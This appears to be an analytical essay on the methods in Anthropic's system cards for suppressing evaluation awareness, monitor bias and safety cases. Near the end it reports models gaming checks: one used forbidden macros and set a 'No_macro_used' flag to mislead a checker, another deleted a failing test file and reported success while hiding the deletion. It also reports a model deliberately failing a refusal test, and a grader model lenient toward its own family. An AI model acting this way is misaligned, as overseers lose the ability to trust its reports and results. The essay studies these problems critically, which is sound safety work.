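Anthropic said the directions in Sonnet 4.5 might represent more than evaluation awareness. For example, a direction might combine awareness with ethical behavior, and subtracting it would then make the model behave worse even if awareness played no part. The company couldn't rule this out but thought it unlikely, because its contrasting prompts didn't mention good or bad behavior.

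But subtracting "Testing vs. Conversation" also pushes the model towards the state of an assistant having an ordinary conversation with a user. That could make it more eager to do what people ask, which would fit the finding that Opus 4.6 mainly became more cooperative with misuse. The sentences about trains can't rule this out, since they involve neither assistants nor users. A better control would contrast two kinds of work for a user, neither of them a test. The controls may also disturb the model's predictions less than the real directions do, even at the same strength.

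The Mythos Preview results partly address this objection. Three directions from different sets of prompts all had broadly similar effects, so an oddity in one pair of sentences can't explain them. However, one of those directions came from descriptions of agents that behave differently when nobody is watching. That direction therefore contains information about bad behavior as well as tests, and the defense Anthropic gave for Sonnet 4.5 doesn't apply to it.

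### How large would have been too large?

The sections on suppression in the system cards for Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview compare the steered model with other models. They don't state how large an increase would have changed the decision to release the model.

The outcome then depends on the comparison model. With its most effective direction subtracted, Opus 4.6 behaved worse than Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 normally did, but better than Sonnet 4.5. It would have failed if Anthropic had required it to be no worse than Opus 4.5, its immediate predecessor, but passed if the standard had been Sonnet 4.5.

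Comparing models is still useful because an audit score means little by itself, and people know from experience how a model like Sonnet 4.5 behaves in real use. But a more capable model can do more harm at the same rate of misbehavior. Anthropic considered Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, but said that its rare misaligned actions could be very concerning because of its abilities.

The final risk ratings are also adjectives, such as "low" and "very low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, published in June, describes the model's alignment as roughly comparable to Opus 4.8's. On June 25, Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low" to match the body of the card. In September, the company raised the rating to "low" for the next version, Fable 5.1, explaining that recent incidents during cybersecurity evaluations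 had made it less certain. Readers can understand that reason without knowing the boundary between "very low" and "low", but they can't work out how large an effect in a suppression experiment would have led to the same change.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* argues that Anthropic underestimates evaluation awareness and states some verdicts more confidently than its methods justify. It also raises the concern that models from the same family as Opus 4.8 do much of the grading and may share its assumptions. It does not conclude that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

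### Combining several kinds of evidence

Anthropic bases its safety case on more than suppression. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 combines three claims: that dangerous goals are unlikely given the training process and experience with earlier models, that the alignment assessment found none, and that the model couldn't have undermined that assessment. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview also covers the monitoring of training and the model's ability to keep secrets or reason without revealing it.

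Researchers suppressed Opus 4.5's awareness of being tested and read the resulting transcripts. They found more of the slightly concerning behavior they had already seen, but no new, extreme kinds. That should lower the probability that this awareness was hiding severe misbehavior, though one experiment can't prove that a model is safe.

The other evidence helps less if it would fail for the same reason. If three kinds of evidence each had a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model, and their errors were independent, all three would miss it only 0.1% of the time. If they all missed it because the model recognized that it was being tested, the figure could be close to 10%. More behavioral tests would therefore add little. Records of real use and evidence about what the model cannot do are less vulnerable.

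The main government test in the Opus 4.5 system card covered the model's behavior, not its internals. The UK AI Security Institute spent eight days testing an early version and found no sabotage of safety research. Without written reasoning, the model mentioned being in a test in 12.7% of cases, compared with 26.5% for Sonnet 4.5. When asked, however, it was slightly better than Sonnet 4.5 at telling tests from real use. The institute said that evaluation awareness complicated its results and that it had tested only a limited set of scenarios.

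The suppression experiments discussed here all used Anthropic's models, so they don't show how other developers would interpret similar effects. Hua guesses that Anthropic does a lot more alignment testing than all the other labs combined. If so, its system cards attract this criticism partly because they report more testing.

### A bias of one tenth of a point

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports a small effect. Researchers asked Mythos 5.1 to grade transcripts of unacceptable behavior, such as misleading a user, and told it that the transcripts came from either another instance of Claude or a different company's model. It graded the same transcripts more leniently when told they came from Claude, by an average of 0.1 points out of 10.

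Anthropic calls this the first clear bias since Opus 4.7, but quite a small one. It matters because developers use Claude models to monitor other Claude models, and a lenient monitor might let misconduct through. Suppose a monitor blocks every transcript with a misconduct score above 5, and scores follow a normal distribution centered on that cutoff with a standard deviation of 2. A uniform shift of 0.1 points would change the decision for about 2% of transcripts. It would change fewer if most scores were far from the cutoff.

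The bias might not be uniform, though. An average of 0.1 points could also mean that the model is 5 points more lenient on one transcript in 50, which would be much more worrying if those were the serious cases. The distribution of the differences would show how uniform the bias is.

A Claude grader's leniency towards other Claude models should matter less in a suppression experiment. If it grades both the normal and the steered versions of another Claude model, any constant leniency cancels out when the scores are compared.

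### Readings without an effect size

The Fable 5.1 card has no separate section on suppressing evaluation awareness. Its section on the model's internals starts with natural language readings. A Claude-based investigator looked for differences between these readings and what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed them.

The patterns included leaving out a warning that the model apparently considered important, and knowingly failing a refusal test because it thought the environment was fake. The reviewers used a five-point scale to rate how informative each pattern was about the model's motives. This rating doesn't measure effect size, how often the pattern occurs, or whether the represented thought changes what the model does. The transcripts can't be used to estimate how often the patterns occur in general, because the researchers mostly used ones that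 monitoring had already flagged as concerning. All the activations came from an early version of the model.

Two cases from the training of Mythos Preview show how much a reader might infer from such descriptions. In one, the model was told not to use macros but used them anyway, and set an unused variable called "No_macro_used" to "True". The readings described this as a trick to mislead an automated checker. In the other, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying the test files. Its solution broke another test, so it deleted that test's file and reported success without mentioning the deletion. The readings referred to a grader at about 10% of tokens, although the model never mentioned grading in its text.

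In the second case, SAE features indicated deliberate rule-breaking but not awareness of a grader. Anthropic was inclined to trust the readings that did indicate this awareness, because so many of them agreed, and suspected that its SAEs were too small to have learned the relevant feature. That may be right, but the system prompt had told the model that it would earn a reward for passing the tests, so the readings could partly reflect information from the prompt. Readings from the same transcript can also be wrong in the same way.

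The deletion is a problem whatever the model was thinking, and it is visible in the transcript. The readings suggest a motive, but Anthropic says it didn't test whether the hidden awareness of a grader had any causal effect in these cases. Researchers could test this by editing the grader out of a description and steering the model with the difference, as Anthropic did when it changed a rhyme's "rabbit" to "mouse". They could then compare how often the model still deletes the file with how often it does so after an equally large edit about something else.
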